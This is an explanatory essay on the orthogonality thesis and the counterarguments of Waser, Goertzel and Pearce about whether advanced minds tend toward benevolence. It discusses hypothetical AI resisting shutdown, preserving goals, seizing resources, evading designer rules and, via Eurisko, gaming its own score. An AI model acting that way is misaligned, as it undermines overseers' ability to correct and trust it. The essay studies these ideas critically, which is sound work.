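# Waser, Goertzel and Pearce on Why Advanced Minds Would Tend Toward Benevolence

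## What the orthogonality thesis says and who disputed it

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind's intelligence is independent of its goals, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any aim, admirable or absurd. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012. It became a main premise in arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, because if good aims do not come with intelligence, someone has to put them there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also defended it. Mark Waser and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought), opposed it, as did the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce. All three thought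 that a sufficiently advanced mind would probably be benevolent.

The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers making a mistake in the goal system, so that the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The natural objection is that a mind capable of this would notice how pointless paperclips are. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote a draft paper, *General purpose intelligence*, against this objection, which he paraphrased as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right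 morality". He aimed the paper at philosophers rather than programmers, and said it would succeed if it forced them to argue for the position instead of assuming it.

### Bostrom's wording

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, go with "more or less any final goal", meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes", as on a graph where each point represents a logically possible agent. One such agent is extremely intelligent and wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

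The thesis depends on what Bostrom meant by "intelligence", which was skill in instrumental reasoning, or "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To show how little this includes, he borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because his point was only that the man could still be a superb planner. He chose this narrow sense of the word for a practical reason, which was that a system can fail every philosophical standard of rationality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

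A critic may suspect that the thesis holds only because of how it defines intelligence. The standard reply, given in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, is that an agent able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as powerful whether or not philosophers agree to call it intelligent.

Bostrom qualified the thesis, noting that a very dim system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence. In the published version of his paper, *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent (his example takes five planets' worth of material to describe).

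The thesis draws on the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an intelligent mind might learn every truth about what is good and still not care. Bostrom gave three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs supply. High intelligence might never lead to the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom argued similarly that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan impeccably while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

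Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. Arbital describes a stronger version, on which what is right must motivate every mind that understands it, and treats this version as incompatible with the orthogonality thesis. One can reconcile the two by denying that the paperclip maximizer really understands what is right. But the machine might predict very accurately everything humans will say and think about right and wrong, and one would then have to explain what it has failed to understand.

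The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. In a footnote, Bostrom warned that even if nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some possible agent pursues paperclips, from a strong form, that such an agent need have no special handicap. The argument for the strong form asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. Humans would have no particular trouble working out how to make many of them. An agent that wants paperclips for nothing faces the same problem and has no obvious reason to be worse at solving it. The strong form should worry people more, but it is also easier to attack, because a critic could try to show that minds with pointless goals end up less capable.

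Bostrom went further in one place, where he called it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This is an engineering claim that needs its own support.

### Why a mind would keep a pointless goal

A superintelligence able to rewrite its own code could presumably rewrite its goals too, so why would it keep making paperclips instead of switching to a better goal? Bostrom's answer builds on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. Most people file a tax return, for example, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

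Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that very different final goals lead to much the same instrumental goals. He called these instrumental goals "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot gains by improving its software, since a better algorithm would improve all its future chess. Before it changes its code, it has to understand the code and state its goals clearly, because a careless edit could damage a goal hidden in the program.

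The robot will also try to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. The robot will resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will gather matter and energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody gave it malice or a fear of death.

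The drive that matters most for the paperclip maximizer is goal preservation, the tendency of a goal-directed agent to keep its final goals unchanged. Arbital illustrates it with the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to die, being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi foresees that if he took the pill, he would act on his new desire and people would die. He refuses it because that outcome is terrible by the values he has now.

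The paperclip maximizer would also refuse a pill that would make it care about all sentient life. It predicts that caring would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and it judges that outcome by its present goal. It need not misunderstand kindness or think badly of it. It never considers whether kindness is better than paperclips, because it judges every action only by how many paperclips will result.

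Bostrom first used this reasoning to reassure readers. He argued in 2003 that a superintelligence that starts out with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. He limited the argument to minds with "a clearly identified top goal". Humans have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal at all, so the reasoning need not hold for them. Bostrom took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. The same limit gives grounds for objection to anyone who doubts that real superintelligences would have such clear goals.

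Even a tidy agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Most of these cases are minor, such as deleting a rarely used part of its goals to save memory. The interesting ones involve other agents. Bostrom noted that an agent may miss good deals if potential partners can inspect its goals and find that they can't trust it. The agent could then benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting the others check. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with a darker case, in which an agent comes to value revenge for its own sake and advertises this to deter attackers. An agent can therefore change its final goals to serve its old ones, but the new goals won't necessarily be kind.

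Without such a change, a paperclip maximizer can be expected to show at most instrumental benevolence, treating others well because doing so serves its goal. Bostrom warned against relying on this. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi may promote human welfare as long as that yields more decimals. Its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity.

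### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defended it at greater length, starting with whether superintelligent agents with nearly arbitrary goals can exist at all. In theory they can, because AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, pursues whatever reward signal it is given, and any measurable goal can supply that signal. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it. Armstrong therefore imagined giving an AIXI-like being some goal, G, and having it design a machine that could run in our world and pursue G. If it succeeds, a real superintelligence with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this, he argued, must believe that for some G a whole society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to find a design, and that no training or evolution could produce one either.

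This argument works better as a challenge than as a proof. The imaginary designer can succeed only if a good design exists, which is the point in dispute. Still, it is hard to name an ordinary goal, even making paperclips, for which one would expect the designer to fail.

In his second step, Armstrong turned from the minds that can exist to the minds that people could make. He argued that if humans can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals. There is little to prove for designs that have a slot for the goal. For other designs, he started from human beings, who have included saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". A digital copy of a person would presumably want what the person wants. His oddest argument was that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. He imagined a program containing a digital hostage and, in place of the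 gunman, a simple routine that checks progress towards a goal G and threatens to erase the rest of the program. The whole program is then a capable agent that pursues G.

The third step extends the claim to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through earlier machines. Armstrong admitted that the thesis looks most vulnerable here, because the process that leads to superintelligence might not be able to produce every kind of goal. He distinguished two objections. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence*, a much stronger claim, means that all such superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals.

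Armstrong argued against convergence by appealing to goal preservation. Builders with goal G would try to keep their creation from drifting away from it, so convergence would have to happen even though they foresaw it and tried to prevent it. He also asked his readers to consider an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. If a human-level AI with goal G could ask an oracle what each possible action would lead to, the two together would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that nobody could ever build an oracle. Armstrong conceded that his case against incompleteness was weaker.

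He claimed less for minds that people could build than for minds that can merely exist. He thought he had made the thesis more likely for buildable minds but had not proved it, and he defended the weaker proposition that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. In the draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that humans could build human-level AIs "with any goal", but he changed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" in the published version.

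Even the bolder wording is about what builders could do, not what they will do. The first advanced AIs will come from a particular team that uses particular methods and aims at a narrow target. Armstrong thought that for such a team, the thesis was mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

### Three ways to deny it

Someone who rejects the thesis may mean that any sufficiently intelligent mind must be benevolent. Armstrong cited András Kornai as an example, who started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. This view directly contradicts Bostrom's and would be false if even one paperclip maximizer were possible.

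A more cautious critic grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible but thinks benevolence is likely in practice, given how people would build and teach AI. Thought experiments about strange minds do not refute this view. Supporting either this view or the opposite one requires evidence about real systems. Goertzel argued in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that showing something scary is possible is very different from arguing that it is likely.

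One can also hold that benevolence follows only for minds with some capacity that planning skill does not include. This view is compatible with Bostrom's definition of intelligence, and it and his thesis can both be true. The practical question is then whether a mind without the extra capacity could still be powerful enough to fill space with paperclips.

Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, argued from game theory that a far-sighted mind would cooperate. The rational agent in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* resolves to be ethical "in order to obtain assistance, prevent interference" and reach its own goals. Waser thought benevolence likely in practice, although he came close to calling it necessary. Armstrong cited him for the view that certain moralities are attractors towards which any AI will tend, given mild starting constraints. But in a later paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed”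 Self*, Waser warned that an artificial self without a good blueprint could endanger humanity. He would not have needed to give this warning if he thought benevolence strictly necessary.

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente and started the OpenCog project, argued that in practice goals depend on intelligence, a view he called the interdependency thesis. He also thought benevolence likely, though with some doubt. In the 2010 essay he thought it possible that real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. At times he leaned towards a stronger claim. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with the Singularity Institute's executive director, he doubted that a superintelligence obsessed with a sufficiently stupid goal is possible.

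Goertzel had worked with the institute he criticised. A university profile, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as its Director of Research. The title overstates his role. By his own account in the IEET essay, he took it while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, never directed any research there except OpenCog, and gave it up some time after the institute dropped the project. He was still an adviser in 2010. He had also co-edited the conference volume that contained Omohundro's paper on the basic drives.

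David Pearce, whose main cause was abolishing suffering through biotechnology, argued that a mind that fully understood suffering would prevent it. He used the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that would excel at formal reasoning and also grasp other subjects' experience from the inside. On this view, the paperclip maximizer is ignorant of something real, however well it plans, and Pearce disagrees with Bostrom partly about whether such a machine should be called a superintelligence.

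## Mark Waser: a far-sighted mind would cooperate

Waser developed his argument in reply to Omohundro's prediction that a chess-playing robot would behave like a sociopath. Waser observed that humans also pursue goals, yet most are not sociopaths. In a 2008 conference paper, he offered humans as an existence proof, a real case showing that a mind can pursue goals without being sociopathic. He later summarised the point by saying that a mind with enough foresight will realise that ignoring others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

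In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2008) repeated his claim that acting ethically is, in mathematical terms, an attractor among all the ways a goal-driven mind could behave. Nearby behaviour drifts towards an attractor, as a marble anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. He also repeated his claim that people do wrong only because they lack foresight and intelligence. He took from the political scientist James Q. Wilson the idea that good behaviour needs more explaining than bad. An example is that most people, most of the time, keep their appetites for food, status and sex within legal limits.

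The human example is weaker evidence than Waser needed. Intelligence and sociability can go together even if the orthogonality thesis is true. His argument requires that foresight makes people sociable, because only then would we expect it to do the same for other minds. But he also cited the primatologist Frans de Waal, who traces human sociability to a long line of ancestors that survived by living in groups, and an AI would have no such ancestors.

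In the same paper Waser proposed widening the definition of intelligence to include the "desire to live and work together in an inclusive community". He wrote that an AI that was intelligent in this sense would pose no existential risk to anyone. That is true, but only because the definition now includes benevolence. A capable AI without that desire would not count as intelligent under this definition, but it would be just as dangerous.

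Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, liked Waser's idea but thought it might hold only among agents of roughly equal ability. He argued that oppressed humans can eventually revolt because they are as capable as their rulers. If one group were vastly more capable than another, he expected members of each group to treat each other ethically, but the stronger group to exploit the weaker. Waser replied in a comment that slavery ended because cooperation was more profitable in the long run, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their masters, so the example didn't test his point. Waser's explanation is also historically doubtful, since slavery in the American South was still profitable on the eve of the Civil War, and slaves in Haiti did end it by revolt.

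### When patience is enough

A standard game, though not Waser's own example, illustrates what foresight can and can't do here. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Once a player has defected, the other never cooperates again.

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Let *P* be what the player gets in each round after cooperation ends. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting now is worth 5 + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and this simplifies to:

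*w* ≥ 2/(5 − *P*)

Between equals, *P* is 1, because both players defect from then on. Cooperating then earns at least as much as defecting for anyone who gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. A player with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting.

Now suppose that one player is strong enough to shrug off retaliation, or can do alone most of what the partnership did. For that player *P* is higher, and the patience needed rises with it:

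| Payoff per round after cooperation ends (*P*) | Smallest weight on the next round at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

Once *P* reaches 3, a player with any weight below 1 does better by defecting. The player with a weight of 0.9 would now get 32 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. To have a weight of 1, a player must be certain that the game will never end and care about the distant future as much as the present.

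Waser's argument is about *w*. A far-sighted mind gives more weight to later rounds, which is a good reason for it to cooperate if it depends on others. But foresight doesn't lower *P*, which tends to be higher for a more capable mind. When *P* is above 3, foresight works against cooperation, because every future round adds to what the strong player gains by having defected. One of Waser's online critics made a similar point in 2010, that some of the ways an AI might destroy humanity come from its taking too long a view.

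### Fox and Shulman's reply

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman pointed to the same weakness. They considered three routes by which intelligence might lead to benevolence, and found each either insufficient or unlikely unless someone designs the AI for it. Waser had relied on the first, instrumental benevolence, which here depends on others being able to reward and punish the AI. He paraphrased their objection as asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that "puny humans can't threaten it".

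Their second route is a lasting benevolent disposition. Being kind by character can benefit an agent more than calculating whether to be kind each time, as it does for Bostrom's promise-keeping agent. This helps only if the AI needs others' trust, so it fails under the same conditions as the first route. The third route is for the AI to come to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes start being kind for the rewards and end up caring, but an AI's tendency to preserve its existing goals is a reason to doubt that it would change in this way.

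Fox also gave a talk on the subject, which the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon described in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Fox used the human treatment of animals, particularly horses, to show the limits of instrumental benevolence. Cannon agreed that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge, but he objected that the animal rights movement is growing. It is growing, but its members don't campaign for horses in the hope of being repaid. If the movement is evidence for anything here, it is evidence for the third route, in a species that was already capable of sympathy.

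Cannon had two better objections. The first was that a mind might defeat its own goal by destroying something the goal depends on. An AI can't go on making money, for example, if it wipes out the economy. For some goals, this gives the AI a reason to keep people around, but only the people the goal requires. Cannon also objected to Fox's assumption that a superintelligence would lack the competing goals that let humans change over time. Existing minds and even existing programs have such conflicts, and Cannon doubted that an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent. This second objection weakens the case against the third route, but a mind whose goals can change may also become less kind.

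Another possible way to save the argument came up in the replies to Waser's posts that year. An AI can't be sure that it is the most powerful mind in existence and may have to deal with a stronger one, so it has a reason to be considerate towards stronger minds. This would give it a reason to be kind to humans only if it expected those minds to judge it by how it treats the weak.

### Intelligence, consciousness and wisdom

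Waser also suggested that clever minds might behave badly because they lack wisdom. In 2010 he started from a definition popular among AGI researchers, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He thought the definition needed an adjective before "goals". Intelligence achieves specified goals, which someone sets in advance, while consciousness achieves personal goals, which the mind regards as its own. Wisdom achieves "maximal" goals, as many and as varied as possible, including other people's. A brilliant person can still smoke, because intelligence serves only the goals they have in mind and it takes wisdom to serve the ones they have overlooked.

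By this standard the paperclip maximizer has very little wisdom, since it can achieve only one goal. Waser objected for a different reason to a mind that has several goals but puts one of them above all of humanity's. He thought this was unwise because the mind gets a modest short-term prize for giving up an endless game in which everyone can gain.

His critics replied that an AI that ignores other people's goals need not be short-sighted. If it doesn't care about those goals, it loses nothing when they go unmet, and an arbitrary mind has no reason to care. Waser protested that he had never called the paperclip maximizer stupid. He said his argument about the endless game applied only to minds with several goals, because a mind with a single goal doesn't care about the long term at all. One critic countered that an AI whose only goal was to make a single paperclip last as long as physically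 possible would care about almost nothing except the long term.

Critics also asked how anyone could count goals, since an agent with a hundred goals can also be described as having only one, to maximise its overall satisfaction. Waser answered that he meant number and diversity equally, and admitted that the counting was difficult. The most damaging complaint was that he had simply defined "wisdom" as whatever makes an AI safe. He denied this, saying he had defined it as having maximal goals, which is not what people normally mean by safety. But he also explained that wisdom was not dangerous because a wise mind tries to achieve all goals, "including yours". His definition leaves open the more important question of whether a very intelligent mind would become wise in this sense.

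The exchange makes his position clearer. He told one critic that redefining intelligence didn't help solve the problem, although he had proposed redefining it two years earlier. By granting that a paperclip maximizer could be intelligent, he also accepted the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. That left him with a claim about minds that have many goals and need other minds.

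### Against Friendly AI

In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, Waser (2010) also proposed a motivational hierarchy with one fixed, abstract goal at the top, "optimal for all (including the machines themselves)". Below it he put reflex-like sensations, emotions and shifts of attention that push behaviour in the right direction. He meant these lower layers to keep the machine behaving reasonably well even when it was immature, mistaken, broken or being sabotaged.

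Waser contrasted his approach with Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. Yudkowsky wanted to derive those goals from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Waser's fullest attack on Friendly AI, *Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than "Friendly AI"*, appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. The same volume included a short paper by Yudkowsky on the value systems of Friendly AI.

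Waser charged that Friendly AI stakes humanity's whole future on one untested approach, bases policy on fear, divides the universe into us and them, and rejects the value of diversity. It also depends on calculating humanity's extrapolated volition, which nobody has discovered how to do. His alternative, rational universal benevolence, extends benevolence to all intelligent selves. He justified it by game theory and the evolution of ethics, and presented it as simple, stable and self-correcting.

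Three years later Waser added that a fixed top goal will protect us only if nothing outside interferes with the machine, the goal doesn't contradict itself, and the programming is certain to stop anything from replacing the goal. These worries are fair but apply equally to the fixed top goal in his own design. If that goal failed, the emotional layers underneath might help, provided they survived whatever had damaged it.

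Waser objected on moral grounds that Yudkowsky's AI would save humanity however many other civilisations it had to sacrifice. He would instead extrapolate the wishes of every self, whatever it is made of. He argued that a selfish policy would also be dangerous, because other minds would see humans as immoral. One can accept the moral objection and still doubt this prediction, because it assumes that the other minds already care about morality, which is what Waser had to show. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would not punish humans for being selfish or reward them for being unselfish.

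### Diversity and built-in emotions

Waser answered Fox and Shulman in 2014. He argued that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, citing Scott Page's work on how diversity improves groups. He concluded that sociability will therefore "always *eventually*" become a stronger drive than sociopathy, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI.

This is the right kind of answer, because it doesn't depend on punishment. In the game above, it means that the payoff from cooperating, which was 3, will eventually exceed anything the AI could get alone. If so, a patient enough mind will always cooperate. But a superintelligence might create its own diversity by building many different minds and cooperating with them. The argument would then imply a community of cooperating machines, which would include humans only if they contributed something the machines could not supply more easily themselves.

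"Eventually" is also little assurance to anyone alive before then, as Waser admitted. Most of his colleagues did not share his belief about diversity, and he took their disagreement as evidence that an insufficiently evolved AI with poorly designed motives could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem". He now wrote that moral sense, not rationality, keeps humans in check.

Waser thought the best policy was to judge actions by their consequences, but nobody can predict consequences reliably, so a mind usually needs rules. Cleverness can also make things worse, because people deceive themselves to cheat more convincingly and use reasoning to justify what they already wanted. Guilt and shame restrain them partly because they can't switch these feelings off. Waser therefore wanted to build in moral emotions that the AI could not edit.

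To show what happens without such limits, Waser turned to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that it did so by locating valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard the team might add, so the team put a small part of the code where the rest could not change it. Waser wanted guilt and shame to be protected in the same way. The example supports his view that free self-modification is dangerous, but protecting part of a small program is much easier than protecting part of a superintelligence.

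He also suggested that a machine might score an action's morality by how much the action helps or hinders other individuals in achieving common instrumental goals, such as survival, self-improvement, efficiency and community. One of his unbreakable emotional rules was that "no self will want to be without peer". Goertzel had argued that ethics might be an attractor only among near equals, and the repeated game shows why. Waser was asking designers to create that condition by making an AI that does not want to outgrow everyone else.

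By this point, little of the argument was about intelligence alone. Waser still held that a far-sighted enough mind would eventually cooperate. But for the period that people worry about most, he relied on designers to build in the right motives and protect them, as Yudkowsky did. The two disagreed about whose good the machine should serve, and about whether emotions or a strict hierarchy of goals would keep it serving that good. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either design.

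### Trade and evolution

The long-run claim rests on the advantages of trade and on the record of evolution. Comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to think that the strong gain from trading with the weak. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuits or 100 repairs, while a person can make 1 circuit or 5 repairs. To make five repairs, the AI must give up making five circuits, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades three circuits for five repairs, both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

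This calculation compares trading only with leaving each other alone, but a powerful AI may also be able to take what it wants. Suppose the land and energy that support the person could run a second machine making 100 circuits an hour. The AI would gain two circuits from an hour of trade and almost a hundred from an hour of using the person's resources. Trade protects the weak when seizing their property is difficult or risky, or when the strong have no better use for it. Waser's remark about slavery has the same gap. Free workers may well produce more than slaves, but that doesn't protect workers who produce less than it takes to keep them alive.

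Waser thought evolution supported his view because, as he saw it, so much computing had gone into giving humans a moral sense. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew the opposite conclusion from evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection operates wherever things vary and compete, and that it will operate on AIs because companies and armed forces compete to use the most effective ones. He expected the AIs that won this competition to be good at gaining power and deceiving others. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, and he thought AIs that looked after their own interests with little regard for humans might likewise last longer.

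The two readings of evolution describe different cases, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cooperation evolved among humans who lived in groups and needed one another, while Hendrycks was writing about how one kind of creature treats another. Humans and AIs are closer to the second case, which favours his reading. But his conclusion is not inevitable, because it depends on what people select for. Wolves that got on with humans became dogs and spread over the world, and friendly AIs could do well in the same way as long as humans decide which ones to copy.

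## Ben Goertzel: in practice, goals depend on intelligence

Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. But in his 2010 essay on the IEET website, he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had a personal reason to care, because commenters on a blog post about OpenCog, his own AGI project, had told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

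He had found no clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he assembled one from conversations and online posts. It claims that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. It adds that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine that starts with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them. And an AGI that reaches a certain level may improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Unless its builders have proved it friendly, it will then probably end up as one of the many minds that do not care about humans.

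Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was fairly plausible and mostly rejected the rest. He argued that human values are probably robust because they have changed greatly over time. But all those changes happened in humans, who kept the same kind of body and much the same feelings, so they are little evidence about a machine whose values are slightly wrong from the start.

Goertzel's better reply to the claim about random minds was that nobody plans to build one. In the first part of his 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, he recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon, a co-author of Muehlhauser's, gave to a class at Rutgers University. She told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she cited random minds. He answered that he wanted to build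 a roughly human-like mind with friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she then said only that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him.

### The interdependency thesis

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel called his own view the interdependency thesis, which holds that "intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He added that in the actual world, levels of intelligence will be "highly correlated with various probability distributions over the space of final goals". In other words, among all the minds that ever come to exist, the very intelligent ones would tend to want different things from the less intelligent ones.

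Goertzel's interdependency thesis is that the probability *P*(*G* | *I*) that a real mind with intelligence *I* has the final goal *G* changes as *I* changes. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because paperclip maximizers could be possible at every level of intelligence and still become rarer as intelligence rises. The interdependency thesis does not specify which goals become more common. The correlation would be just as strong if very intelligent minds usually gave up paperclips for pure mathematics, or for conquering galaxies, and cared about nobody.

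Goertzel expected pointless goals to be rare because he thought that some goals are stupid and that a real system given such a goal would probably lose it as it learned.

Goertzel's example of a stupid goal was reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. In his own work, he had long defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that standard, a machine that filled the universe with Mickey Mouses would be very intelligent. He felt that the definition left something out, because the goal was "out of harmony with the Cosmos". When Muehlhauser said he didn't know what this meant, Goertzel offered a rough test. A goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it when left free to interact with the universe and to change its top goals in the light of experience.

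The test makes the idea clearer, but if "stupid" means "unlikely to survive experience", a goal's stupidity can't explain why it wouldn't survive. The test also assumes that the machine is willing to change its top goals, and whether a superintelligence would be willing was the point in dispute.

Goertzel argued that real systems lose such goals because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other kinds of thinking. A real system would therefore depend partly on processes outside its deliberate control, as people depend on habit, and these might carry it away from some goals and towards others. He called this a strong intuition and said he had no rigorous argument for it. He applied it to Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence, so he thought a superintelligence with this goal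 would very likely end up with a less idiotic one once it was connected to the real world.

Pi was a poor example for Goertzel to use. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that people already spend their lives on pi, proving theorems about it, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers to calculate it. There is always another decimal, so a machine that wants as many as possible can use all the intelligence and hardware it can get. Goals might still drift in the way Goertzel described, but his argument gives no reason to expect them to drift towards kindness. If a machine could lose interest in pi this way, it could also lose interest in human welfare.

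### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser asked whose goals made the Mickey Mouse universe stupid. It is stupid by human goals, but a machine that wanted it would be acting sensibly by its own goals. He also noted that neither man's definition of intelligence excluded the goal. Muehlhauser's was "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to get what one wants in many kinds of situation. Goertzel replied that Muehlhauser was just insisting on his own view of intelligence. He predicted that in a hundred years the smartest beings on Earth would think the point was rubbish, though he had no precise alternative yet.

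Muehlhauser got around this by no longer using the word "intelligence". He asked whether a machine with a vastly superhuman ability to achieve complex goals would, if it wanted the Mickey Mouse universe, decide to want something else. He thought this unlikely because of goal preservation, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

Goertzel answered partly by asking who cares what is possible "in principle". He returned to the point three years later in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He wrote that thermodynamics allows your head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, a possibility nobody spends much time worrying about.

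This is a fair point against anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. But we can use physics to show that the chicken is extremely improbable, and nobody has a comparable calculation for the paperclip maximizer. The point also doesn't answer Muehlhauser, who was asking what a machine would do once it had the goal, not how likely anyone was to build it.

Goertzel also criticized the general argument behind goal preservation. Bostrom held that certain instrumental goals help with a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel objected that a wide range might mean 90% or 0.01%, and nobody knows enough to say which. He also thought that the step from "useful" to "likely" assumed something like natural selection among AIs. Muehlhauser replied that it assumes only that AIs plan. An intelligent system looks for ways to reach its goals,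 he argued, and will try to get around any rules its designers write to block the useful ones.

Muehlhauser was right about planning. Goertzel was right that "wide range" is too vague to support a prediction about most future AIs, but a prediction about one machine doesn't require knowing what percentage of AIs would behave the same way. If the Mickey Mouse machine chooses whatever it expects to produce the most Mickey Mouses, it has a reason to keep its goal.

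Goertzel doubted that a superhuman mind would choose its actions that way at all. He said that calling such a mind an optimizer is like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but explains little of what humans do. This answers the objection, since Bostrom's own early argument covered only minds with a clear top goal. But it also weakens Goertzel's own thesis, which is about final goals. If a mind is too strange for us to describe in terms of goals, we have no more reason to expect it to be kind than to make paperclips.

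Goertzel also had no evidence that capable minds stop being optimizers. He had even sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, although he thought it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

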